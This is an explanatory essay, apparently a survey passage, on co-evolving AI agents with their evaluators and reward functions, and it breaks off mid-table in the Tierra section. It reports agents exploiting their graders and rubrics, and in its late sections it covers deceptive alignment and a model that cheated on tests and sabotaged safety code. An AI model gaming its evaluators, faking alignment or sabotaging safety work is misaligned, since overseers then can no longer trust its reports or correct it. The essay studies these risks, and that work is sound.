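S is the number of successes and F the number of failures. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each success rate is after these results, if all rates were equally plausible beforehand. For a candidate with 4 successes in 4 trials, the probability that the true rate lies below x is x⁵. Setting x⁵ = 0.05 gives a best-belief score of about 0.55. A candidate with 18 successes in 20 trials scores about 0.73 and ranks higher, although its raw success rate is 90% rather than 100%. In the actual runs, a candidate needed at least five results to be eligible.

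### What the replacement rule guarantees

Let Q(e) be the share of anchor items that evaluator e judges correctly. If the program tested every evaluator on the whole anchor, each replacement would raise Q, because a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher. An anchor with 100 equally weighted items would therefore allow at most 100 replacements.

In practice, the program has only estimates. If each estimate is within η of the true value, a replacement can lower Q by at most 2η. For example, suppose η is 0.05. The current evaluator has a true score of 0.70 and an estimate of 0.66, while a challenger has a true score of 0.62 and an estimate of 0.67. The challenger replaces the current evaluator because its estimate is higher, and accuracy on the anchor falls by 0.08.

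The guarantee covers only the anchor. A reviewer can get better at judging human-written papers without getting better at judging what the evolving writers produce, and a better reviewer does not guarantee better writers. Each epoch is mathematically an ordinary search with a fixed criterion, so the analysis of the Huxley Gödel Machine applies within it. There is no corresponding proof that a series of such searches leads to any particular outcome.

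### Coders and their reviewers

DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, includes tests that check an agent's code. Iacob and colleagues added a reviewer to judge each patch (a proposed code change) and used its verdicts alongside the test results. The reviewer's anchor was a set of patches that had passed or failed the tests. The baseline used the Huxley search on a similar workspace with a fixed evaluator.

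In single runs on two coding benchmarks, the Red Queen coder did slightly better than the baseline on tasks held back from the search. On the first, it solved 23 of 28 tasks (82.1%) and the baseline solved 21 (75.0%). With more reasoning effort, it led by two tasks at the medium setting and one at the high setting. The Red Queen search used about 587 million tokens (units of text) to find its winning coder, while the baseline search used 429 million. The baseline search continued to 2.5 billion tokens but found nothing better. On the second benchmark, Polyglot, the Red Queen coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%) and the baseline solved 116 (69.9%).

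The reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The reviewer changed three times before the winning coder appeared, and its anchor score rose each time, from 0.03 to 0.12, 0.19 and 0.22. This improvement did not carry over to the patches it judged during the search, where all the reviewers before the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing ones. Iacob and colleagues write that these reviewers gave the search "almost no signal". The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also accepted only 35% of working ones, and it took over after the winning coder had appeared.

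A likelier explanation is that the coder and the reviewer shared code. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% either changed parts that both roles used or changed both roles at once. For example, the first edit in the winning line made the reviewer consult the existing code before deciding and gave the coder a new checklist. Evolving an evaluator may therefore have helped the coder by producing useful code, even while the evaluator's scores were poor. The two-task lead could also be due to chance.

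### Papers and proofs without a benchmark

When agents write papers, no test can make up for a bad reviewer. To compare the evolved writers, Iacob and colleagues had each one write 100 papers and gave them to four AI reviewers. The table shows how many papers each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Origin | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, about five times the cost |
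|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | Published prompt | 1% | 2% | **5%** |
| DGM-H | Published HyperAgents code | 12% | **43%** | 40% |
| HGM-H | The baseline's search | 64% | 81% | **86%** |
| Red Queen | The same search as the Red Queen writers | 10% | 29% | **31%** |
| Average | | 21.8% | 38.8% | **40.5%** |

The figures in each column vary widely because acceptance depends heavily on the reviewer. One of the four reviewers came from the system under test, but excluding it makes little difference. The averages become 25.7%, 42.0% and 43.7%, so the Red Queen writers keep a large lead. The extra computation added less than two percentage points.

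It is less certain what the writers got better at. Their improvement transferred to reviewers they had not evolved against, which is better evidence than success with one judge. But the same language model, GPT-5.5, powered the writers and all four reviewers, so the reviewers may share weaknesses that the writers evolved to exploit. No person judged the papers, so the result doesn't show that scientists would find them better.

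The results for mathematical proofs depend more on the choice of judge. Agents wrote proofs for 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three AI graders scored them from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, the baseline 3.73, and IMO25, a hand-designed system for such problems, 4.07. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover, the averages were 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08, so the prover still beat the baseline but no longer led IMO25. With only 20 problems, the standard errors on the full panel were around 0.4, larger than the prover's lead over IMO25.

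The graders also disagreed about complete proofs. The Red Queen grader gave full marks to 60% of the prover's solutions, while the other two gave them to 40% and 45%. For IMO25, all three gave full marks to 55%. The prover may have learned to exploit its own grader's weaknesses. But on a separate set of proofs, that grader agreed with human marks more closely than the others did, so it may have recognised good work that they missed. Human marks for these 20 solutions could distinguish the two explanations, but only AI graders marked them.

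### Reviewers that favour AI-written papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of human-written papers in a test set and between 64% and 86% of the AI-written ones from the three writers. In the Red Queen system, the researchers tried to correct this bias by changing the reviewer's fitness function. After a replacement, the papers by AI writers that the old reviewer had accepted form an "adversarial pool", and new reviewers gain points for rejecting them:

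reviewer's score = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

Here p₊ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of bad anchor papers it rejects, and r is the share of the pool it rejects. "Good" and "bad" refer to the original human decisions. For example, a lenient reviewer with p₊ = 0.9, p₋ = 0.8 and r = 0.2 scores 0.70, while a stricter one with p₊ = 0.7, p₋ = 0.9 and r = 0.8 scores 0.775. The lenient reviewer is right more often on the anchor papers, but including the pool in the score reverses the ranking.

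The reviewer that this process selected accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of those by the Red Queen writers, so the bias in acceptance rates had disappeared. But it was less accurate on the human-written papers, at 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the baseline's reviewer.

Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody measured whether they are. In the pool, every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted counts as a mistake. Machado and colleagues retrained the painting classifier on the same assumption, and it came to reject pictures that people had bred and liked. A reviewer under this rule could likewise learn to penalise the style of AI-written papers regardless of their content.

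### Which parts of the method matter

Iacob and colleagues removed parts of the system in further runs with smaller models. When they kept the reviewer fixed in the paper task, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. The fixed reviewer was 78% accurate on the anchor, compared with 91% to 95% in runs that replaced the reviewer.

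The evidence for the other parts is weaker. Accuracy was 95.0% with everything enabled, 92.9% without erasure and 91.2% without the adversarial pool, but each figure had an uncertainty of 7 to 11 points. Erasure had a clearer effect on the search itself. Without it, old verdicts outweighed new ones, so the ranking of agents hardly changed when a new reviewer took over, and replacements eventually stopped.

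In the proof task, the full system's grader agreed exactly with human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a control with a fixed evaluator and 58.8% for the system without the adversarial pool. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, but the order of the scores suggests that replacing evaluators is not enough to improve them. The full system's prover also scored higher than the control's, at 3.60 out of 7 compared with 3.05, again with wide overlap.

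### How little outside information is enough

The anchors in these experiments contained about a hundred human judgements for papers and proofs. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only ten reference items to evolve a scoring method together with an agent's skills. Its system, Double Ratchet, combines small "detectors" that each look for one kind of fault. It selects combinations that agree with the ten items and also checks whether they agree with each other on unlabelled work. A second anchor, kept out of the search, serves as an audit.

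The researchers compared Double Ratchet with a loop that used the correct answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric. Across programming, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet achieved between 88% and 110% of that loop's improvement. If the loop with correct answers raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, 88% of that improvement would raise it to 58.8.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the scoring method collapsed into a detector that never found a fault. Agreement among detectors can't prevent this, since detectors that never find a fault agree perfectly. Even with the anchor, the agent evolved report-writing skills that exploited the rubric, and an independent judge caught the problem. The researchers added one detector to fix it. A judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the evolved reports to the originals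 in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) starts with even less: a written instruction and the initial state of the files or database it refers to. A language model generates examples of correct results, wrong results and near misses, then writes a program that tells them apart. This program becomes the fitness function for evolving the agent's workflow. It stays fixed during each search, but the system may revise it afterwards.

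For 30 tasks that involved working with files, the evaluators correctly classified all 141 invented results. This was a weak test because Claude had produced both the results and the evaluators. The evaluators later agreed with the benchmark's own checker on 113 of the 122 distinct results that agents produced. Evolution under these evaluators raised the number of tasks solved from 6 to 18 for a weaker model, GLM-5.2, and from 27 to 30 for Claude. Part of the gain may come from trying more often, because the experiment didn't include an agent that got the same number of attempts without evolving.

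The weaker model's final results included three that passed the evolved evaluator but failed the benchmark's checker. In one task, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each of eight empty folders. The evaluator checked only five of them, and the agent had left out the other three. VeriEvolve compared this result with a correct one by Claude, turned the differences into new test cases and added the missing folders to the evaluator. The agent then solved the task. VeriEvolve also repaired the other two evaluators, but the weaker model still couldn't pass them.

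The researchers never used the benchmark's checker to score candidates during evolution, but they did use it to decide which evaluators were good enough, to find the three mistakes and to confirm Claude's results. They found that disagreements between the two models would also have flagged all three mistakes, along with 10 of the weaker model's 18 correct results. Li and colleagues observe that the Red Queen Gödel Machine and similar systems also depend on an outside source (a benchmark, a formal checker or human judgement) to validate each improved evaluator.

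### A fitness function for rubrics

People agree so little on some questions that an anchor made of their answers may be unreliable. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, take up the question of how well chatbots give emotional support. They evolve a rubric, a list of qualities that AI judges score from 1 to 10, and give the rubric itself a fitness:

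F = discrimination × reliability × transfer × orthogonality

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. Discrimination measures how well the rubric separates different chatbots, and reliability measures how stable its scores are when repeated. Transfer measures how well the rubric works on a kind of conversation held back from the search, and orthogonality measures how little its qualities overlap. The combined score is literally a higher-order fitness function, M in the earlier notation, because it rates the evaluator.

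In each generation, a language model proposes three changes, such as adding a quality, adding a practice conversation or dropping something. The program accepts the best change only if it raises F, and it stops after four generations without improvement. The rubric began with seven qualities that people had written and grew to eleven over eleven generations.

Multiplying the factors makes it harder to game the score by maximising one of them. Suppose a rubric's factors are 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, which multiply to F = 0.101. Dropping a useful quality reduces the overlap and raises orthogonality to 0.9, but discrimination falls to 0.2 and transfer to 0.6. The sum rises from 2.4 to 2.5, while F falls to 0.086. In the actual run, the program repeatedly rejected a change of this kind, which would have removed "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice.

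None of the four factors measures whether a high-scoring reply helps anyone. A rubric that rewarded short words could separate chatbots, give stable results, work across topics and overlap with nothing else. In this system, the people who wrote the first qualities and the language models that propose and score new ones keep the rubric focused on its subject. The product of the four factors only determines which of their suggestions make the rubric better at measuring.

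As evidence for the rubric, Huang and colleagues show that judges based on different models rank chatbots similarly and that the rubric's scores reproduce a known order of ability. Those checks could miss an error that all the models share. On conversations where people had rated the support, the rubric's correlation with their ratings was about 0.40, or only 0.15 by a measure that handles tied ratings better. The researchers acknowledge that their checks don't replace a study in which people use the same rubric. They also did not evolve chatbots to score highly on it, so it is unknown how well the rubric would work on candidates selected to exploit it.

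### When a model judges itself

Iacob and colleagues warn that if the human decisions used as the anchor are noisy or biased, evaluators can drift over successive epochs while their measured accuracy rises. Even a good anchor limits evaluators to the distinctions it contains. Without any anchor, the system has to rely on its own judgement to assess its evaluators.

Self-rewarding language models are an example. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, introduced by Yuan and colleagues in 2024, that trains a model on preferences derived from its own judgements, and a later method that also trains the model to judge better by having it compare judgements. Iacob and colleagues cite studies in which language models recognised and preferred their own writing, and other research which found that this preference can persist even when the writing is worse. They also cite studies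 in which feedback loops led models to optimise a score while undermining its purpose.

These findings suggest how drift can happen. Suppose a model slightly prefers long answers. Training on its own preferences makes its answers longer, and it rates the new answers higher, which looks like progress. The next version of the judge comes from the same model, so it is unlikely to detect the change. The same problem arose in the earlier example of images that carried their own weights.

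A system can get some independent information without labels by checking facts. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) evolve an agent and its evaluator during a single task, without benchmark scores or correct answers. The evaluator uses tools to inspect the agent's work, for instance by reading spreadsheet cells to check that the totals add up. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if a fixed reviewer, shown their two reports in both orders, prefers the new report as better supported both times. The table shows how many of 600 office tasks in AutomationBench each method completed, averaged over three runs.

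| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, adapted to work without an anchor | 33.7% |
| Verify by Doing with a fixed evaluator | 35.4% |
| Verify by Doing | **37.0%** |
| Search guided by the benchmark's scores | 42.6% |

Self-generated feedback therefore helped, but less than outside scores did. Evolving the evaluator added only 1.6 points, slightly less than the typical variation between runs, although it also helped on the study's two other sets of tasks. In a separate test, the initial and evolved evaluators chose among the same six attempts, and the evolved ones picked a successful result 4.6 percentage points more often. Because the attempts were the same, the gain must have come from better choices by the evaluators.

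In DUET, Gao and colleagues alternate between improving an agent and improving its grader, and neither update uses correct answers. They normally use a small labelled set only to decide when to stop and which versions to keep. Performance was similar when they skipped this step and ran the system for a fixed number of rounds.

Neither experiment shows that self-judging systems stay accurate over a long run. Verify by Doing lasts three rounds and starts afresh with each task, so its errors have little time to build up. The agent, the evaluator and the fixed reviewer all use the same language model, so they can misread the evidence in the same way. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook the date on a file for the date of a transaction, and the system chose a wrong result. Lin and colleagues list such shared errors as a limitation of the method, along with effects that are delayed or that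 the evaluator cannot inspect.

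## Evolved rewards and preferences inside the individual

Evolution can also give each candidate an internal mechanism for judging what happens to it. Many things that injure an animal also hurt, so the animal learns to avoid them during its own life. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call such a mechanism a motivation system and argue that it has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. The critics in Todd and Werner's simulation also inherited their preferences, but used them to judge other individuals' songs.

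Selection favours individuals with high fitness across generations, while each individual learns during its lifetime to repeat behaviour that its inherited reward function scores highly. The programmer can either write the fitness function or let survival determine which individuals reproduce, and in both cases the reward function can evolve.

### Ackley and Littman's world

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether individuals could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Ackley was looking for the least informative teacher possible, and Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* quotes him giving "death" as his answer.

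The simulated world is a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to hide in. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or health, and it passes on its genes only if it reproduces first. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and its weights change as the agent learns. The evaluation network turns the same input into a number rating how good the situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. If the rating rises after a move, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if it falls, the agent becomes less likely to do so.

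In the modern reconstruction described in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026), the signal from a plant is 1 when the agent is next to it and falls linearly to 0.5 at a distance of four cells. Suppose an agent's evaluation is 0.6 times this signal. When the agent moves from three cells away to two, the signal rises from 0.67 to 0.83 and the evaluation from 0.40 to 0.50, so the agent learns to approach plants. If a mutation changes 0.6 to −0.6, the same move lowers the evaluation from −0.40 to −0.50, and the agent learns just as efficiently to avoid its food.

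Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original study reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings needed to repeat it. They rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each strategy, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that use short lists of weighted rules instead of neural networks. The table shows the average number of steps before a population died out.

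| Strategy | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | **1,075** | **1,277** |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | – |

Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but evolution contributed little. Populations that only learned, using evaluation networks that evolution had not shaped, lasted nearly as long. Neural agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. The short trials may partly explain this. An agent with full energy can go about 333 steps without eating, so a 2,000-step trial gives evolution little time to work, while learning helps from the start. The type of learner mattered more than whether it evolved, since rule lists that only learned outlasted neural networks that learned and evolved.

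Children in this world inherit their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned. In a separate experiment with about a million individuals, Ackley and Littman let parents pass on learned improvements directly. According to *Out of Control*, solutions to complicated problems were almost twice as good. Animals can't do this, so each newborn has to inherit a sense of what is good and learn the rest.

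### The best reward for a given learner

Most reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward, starts with a reward function that a person has written. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function evolution would favour, and defined the best one as:

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here r is a reward function, and h is the complete history of a life that agent A spends learning from r. F gives this life a fitness score, and E[F(h)] is the average score over chance events and all the environments the agent might be born into. "Argmax" selects the r with the highest average. In the notation of the three images, the average is a higher-order criterion M, because it scores the evaluator r by the lives that r produces. The agent learns only from r and has no access to F.

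Their main example is an agent that needs food and water. It lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and these corners differ from one life to the next. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst for longer, with a 10% chance at each step that thirst returns. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness rises by 1 for each step the agent is not hungry, and thirst has no direct effect on it.

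Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a fixed reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. They did not use an evolutionary algorithm, though one could carry out the same search. An agent lived for 75,000 steps, and the reward function that led to the most fitness was this one:

| State | Fitness gained per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
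| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent receives 0.04 more reward per step when it isn't thirsty, although its fitness is the same either way. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalized being thirsty while hungry, and a penalty of 0.04 gave the best results. In the last two rows, the reward is higher when the agent is thirsty, but Singh and colleagues leave these rows out of their analysis because the agent is so rarely free of hunger.

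This is because the agent learns by estimating the future reward of each action in each situation. It updates each estimate using the reward it has just received and its estimate for the next situation. If only meals are rewarded, the agent learns the value of drinking only after the value of a meal has spread back through every step of the walk from the water to the food. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the reward immediately. A drink prevents thirst for about 10 steps, so it is worth roughly 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, a little less than the 0.51 that a meal adds. If the penalty were 0.4, a drink would be worth about 4, nearly eight times as much as a meal, and the agent could collect a high reward by staying near the water. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept agents free of thirst for longer, but these agents ate too rarely.

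Water is useful in every environment, so evolution can build its value into the reward function an agent is born with, but its location changes from life to life, so each agent has to learn where to find it.

A second article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent for which a direct copy of fitness is almost useless as a reward. A simulated bird lives among three short dead-end corridors, nine cells in all. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same cell. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird plans its moves with a model it builds from experience. But the model doesn't include where the bird has recently been, so it predicts food in places where the bird has found food before.

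The possible rewards have two parts:

r = β₁ · satiated + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

"Satiated" is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0 for an action the bird has just repeated and close to 1 for one it has not tried for a long time.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (doing something different) | Worms eaten |
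|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | **408.7** |

With the best reward, an action that the bird last took 10 steps ago earns 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm. This leads the bird to search the corridors systematically, which makes up for the memory its model lacks. When the bird is rewarded only for eating worms, it acts on its faulty predictions and gets stuck.

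Singh and colleagues also found a reward function that led to something like play. Food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to eat on the step after opening one or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant for a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this reward function practised finding and opening the empty boxes, and ate at almost their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

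All these results depend on the agent's limitations. An agent that lived long enough, sensed everything relevant and used a learning method that always converges on the best behaviour could learn with fitness itself as its reward. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best to maximise its number of descendants directly. Valuing intermediate things such as food and sex helps only agents that lack this understanding.

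A milder alternative is a shaping reward, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and whose effect wears off as the agent learns. This would not help the bird, because even its best plan under the fitness-based reward fails to find worms. The bird needs a reward that permanently changes what it tries to do.

### Language models that write reward functions

Searching thousands of number grids works for hunger and thirst, but a reward for a robot hand may combine joint angles, speeds and contact forces in many more ways. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues released in 2023, has the language model GPT-4 write the reward as a program. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, then writes a batch of reward functions. A simulated robot trains with each one, and a fixed task score identifies the best. GPT-4 then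 receives the best function, along with figures on how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes an improved batch. On 83% of 29 tasks, robots trained with Eureka's rewards performed better than robots trained with rewards written by human experts.

Eureka closely fits the formula of Singh and colleagues. The program GPT-4 writes is r, the robot is the learner A, and the task score is F. People still write F, but choosing a score such as "distance covered" is usually much easier than writing a reward that teaches a robot to walk.

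The program that writes the reward function can itself evolve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pair a task agent, which writes the reward function, with a self-editing meta agent like the one in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, and keep an archive of the resulting programs. During evolution, the reward functions had to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. In the final test, the evolved agents had to write a reward function for a task they had not practiced, raising the robot's torso as high as possible.

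| Source of the reward function | Median test score |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.060 |
| Evolution without an archive | 0.116 |
| Evolution with a fixed meta agent | 0.213 |
| Default reward, which pays directly for torso height | 0.348 |
| Earlier method, adapted to the task by hand | 0.348 |
| Full system | **0.372** |

The full system's rewards almost always led the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted method often produced robots that merely stood tall. Rewarding a robot directly for height is equivalent to copying fitness into the reward, and here too a different reward did better. But the lead over the default reward is small, and the difference from the hand-adapted method was not statistically significant over five runs each. Much of the improvement over the initial agent came from more basic fixes. That agent's reward functions often failed to run because they used variables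 that did not exist, and the evolved agents built up notes on which variables were valid and how to scale the rewards.

Zhang and colleagues kept the language model, the tasks and the scoring fixed, and in their main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing parents. A changing task can help. When Iacob and colleagues put growing obstacles in the walking robot's path, all five of their searches led to jumping, compared with three of five without obstacles. In both systems, the reward and the code that writes it evolve, while a person still decides what counts as walking or jumping well.

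A machine-discovered learning rule published in *Nature* in 2025 lies just outside this group. A learning rule determines how an agent changes after it receives a reward, like the method the hungry and thirsty agent used to update its estimates. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to produce such a rule while many agents used it to learn video games, adjusting the network so that the agents collected more reward. The agents also learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. The rule beat the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games not used to discover it.

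In terms of the formula, Oh and colleagues searched over the learner A and kept r fixed. They discovered a rule for how agents learn from a reward, including what the agents predict along the way. The games supplied the reward, and the researchers judged the rule by total reward. They adjusted the network using gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the result, rather than mutation and selection. Their result shows that a machine can improve on human designs for learning, but the agents' goals came from the designers of the games.

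### When inherited preferences and fitness come apart

A reward function evolved this way suits one kind of learner and one set of environments. If either changes, the reward may no longer serve fitness. Suppose the worms in the bird's world start reappearing in the same cell. A bird that stays there can eat at every step, but because it keeps repeating the same action, the best reward function from the earlier world gives it only 0.147 each time. A tour of all three corridors takes 16 moves without repeating one and gives about 0.93 per move. The bird therefore gets more reward by eating briefly and moving on, although it would eat more by staying.

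More experience would not help, because the bird learns from its reward, not its fitness. A better model or planner would only make its tours more efficient. Over many generations, selection could lower the weight on doing something different, if the population survived that long. Until then, the most capable learners would not necessarily be the fittest.

Inherited goals can also deteriorate in an unchanging world. Ackley and Littman ran the simulation of one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and the population eventually died out. They attribute this partly to shielding, in which good behaviour protects bad genes from selection. For example, an agent might be born with an action network that makes it flee from carnivores and an evaluation network that wrongly rates carnivores as good. If the agent reproduces before learning overrides its instinct, the faulty goal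 does it little harm and passes to its children. Such faults can accumulate until the agents need to learn something new, and learning then makes their behaviour worse.

Ackley had trouble improving on these genes by hand, because changes that helped an agent during its lifetime seemed to hurt its population. According to *Out of Control*, he edited some evolved agents to use resources the others had missed. The edited agents did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and he doubted they would last more than 300 generations.

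*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), applies the two-level picture to machine learning. Training adjusts a neural network to do well on a base objective, such as a score in a game. Some networks may learn to search for actions that achieve an objective of their own, which the paper calls a mesa-objective. Training selects for behaviour, so it can't distinguish a network that pursues the base objective from one that pursues something else but gets the same results on the training tasks. The two would behave differently only in new situations. In the most worrying case, a network would understand that it was in training and perform well to keep its objective from being changed.

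Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people want food, sex, status and the company of their children, and few care how many copies of their genes exist. The desire for sex evolved because sex led to children, but contraception now lets many people satisfy that desire without reproducing.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to this comparison in 2023, arguing that training a network is more like a person's lifetime learning than like evolution, and that the human gap between goals and genes is therefore little evidence about trained networks. Natural selection changes genes, not the connections in a person's brain. The genes build a brain with certain innate rewards, and the brain then learns for decades without further correction from selection, whereas training adjusts the network's own weights at every step. The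 corresponding human question would be whether people come to value what their innate rewards reinforce, and they often do.

This objection is strong against predicting directly from human history, but it does not rule out a gap, since lifetime learning can also attach to the wrong thing. In the bird's case, learning worked as intended but the reward measured the wrong thing. A trained network may also have a different problem, where the reward is right but two different goals would have earned it equally well.

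Critics also question whether evolution has an objective from which people could depart. Biological fitness is not a target set in advance, so on this view a desire for sweet food was never a failed attempt to produce a desire for descendants. This is a fair objection to describing evolution as an engineer whose plan went wrong. But the same mechanism still applies to training, which also favours whatever succeeds, and there the designer does have a target.

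Experiments give better evidence than the analogy. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles just as skilfully. Their abilities had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. This does not establish a mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because a habit of running to the right would produce the same behaviour without any internal search.

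Language models can learn tendencies broader than the behaviour that earned the reward. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. It also sabotaged safety research code in some tests, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. When they instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so it alone did not determine which preferences the model acquired.

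## Selection without a scoring function

Ackley and Littman's agents reproduced if they stayed alive long enough and gathered enough energy, and no part of the program scored them. The same implicit selection can arise wherever programs copy themselves and compete for limited time, space or energy.

Suppose a computer's memory has room for 100 self-copying programs. At first, 90 of them have 80 instructions and 10 have 40. The computer runs each program in turn, just long enough for it to copy one instruction, so a short program copies itself in 40 turns and a long one in 80. After 80 turns, each long program has become two and each short one four. The computer then deletes programs at random until 100 are left. The short programs' share rises from 10% to 18%, and in the next three rounds to 31%, 47% and 64%. An observer who counts the copies afterwards can say that the short programs are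 twice as fit, but the computer never compared the two kinds.

### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes the best-known world of this kind. Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, designed its machine language so that programs would often still work after a mutation, which is rarely true of ordinary machine code. A run goes as follows:

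1. Ray places a single program of 80 instructions in the soup. He wrote this "ancestor" by hand, and all it can do is copy itself.
2. The ancestor searches for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length.
3. It reserves a free block of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and releases the copy, which then runs independently. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.
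4. A "slicer" gives every program a short turn on the computer.
5. Once the soup is 80% full, a "reaper" removes the program at the top of a queue whenever space runs short. New programs join at the bottom, so older programs tend to die first, but a program that makes errors moves up.
6. Throughout the run, random bit flips alter instructions in the soup and in new copies.

The ancestor and its descendants fill the soup after about 400,000 steps, when there are some 375 of them.

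Two of Ray's rules made parasites possible. A program can write only in its own blocks, but it can read and run code anywhere. To jump to another piece of code, it searches for the nearest matching pattern instead of using an exact address. The ancestor's copying procedure begins with the pattern 1100, and the ancestor itself ends with 1110. If a mutation changes the first pattern to 1110, the program's search for its own end stops at the start of the copying procedure. It then calculates its length as 45 instructions and leaves the copying procedure out of its offspring. When the offspring needs this procedure, its search continues into neighbouring programs, finds a complete copy and runs it there. The offspring can then reproduce, and it does so quickly because it is short.

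Parasites of this kind usually appeared within the first few million steps. They competed with their hosts for space but did not damage the hosts' code. When parasites became too common, many had no host within reach. Their searches failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered as the parasites died.

| Newcomer | Instructions | How it reproduces | What becomes an advantage for others |
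|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself | Copying in fewer steps |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying procedure | Resisting parasites |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, while the first parasite fails beside it | Getting around the resistance |
| Second parasite | 51 | Survives alongside resistant hosts | A new defence |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and takes over the processor of any parasite that runs its code | Cooperating with close relatives, once the parasites have died out |
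| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only next to a similar program | Exploiting the cooperation |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures the processors they pass to each other | |

Ray tested some of these relationships in separate runs. When he put the 45-instruction parasite in a soup with the ancestor, the two coexisted indefinitely. When he put it between two resistant hosts, it multiplied briefly and then died out. The parasite's code was the same in both cases, so its fitness depended on its neighbours. Parasites also affected which hosts could live together. In a soup with 20 sizes of host and no parasites, only the eight smallest sizes survived after 30 million steps. With a parasite present, 15 sizes survived a run of similar length.

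Ray concludes that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". The phrase suits the parasites and their successors, since he had designed only the ancestor, and only to copy itself. But he also chose how a program's turn depends on its length. In Tierra, the turn is proportional to the length raised to a power p. For the two kinds of program in the earlier example, p alone determines which kind spreads:

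| Power p | Turns to copy 40 instructions | Turns to copy 80 instructions | Which kind spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
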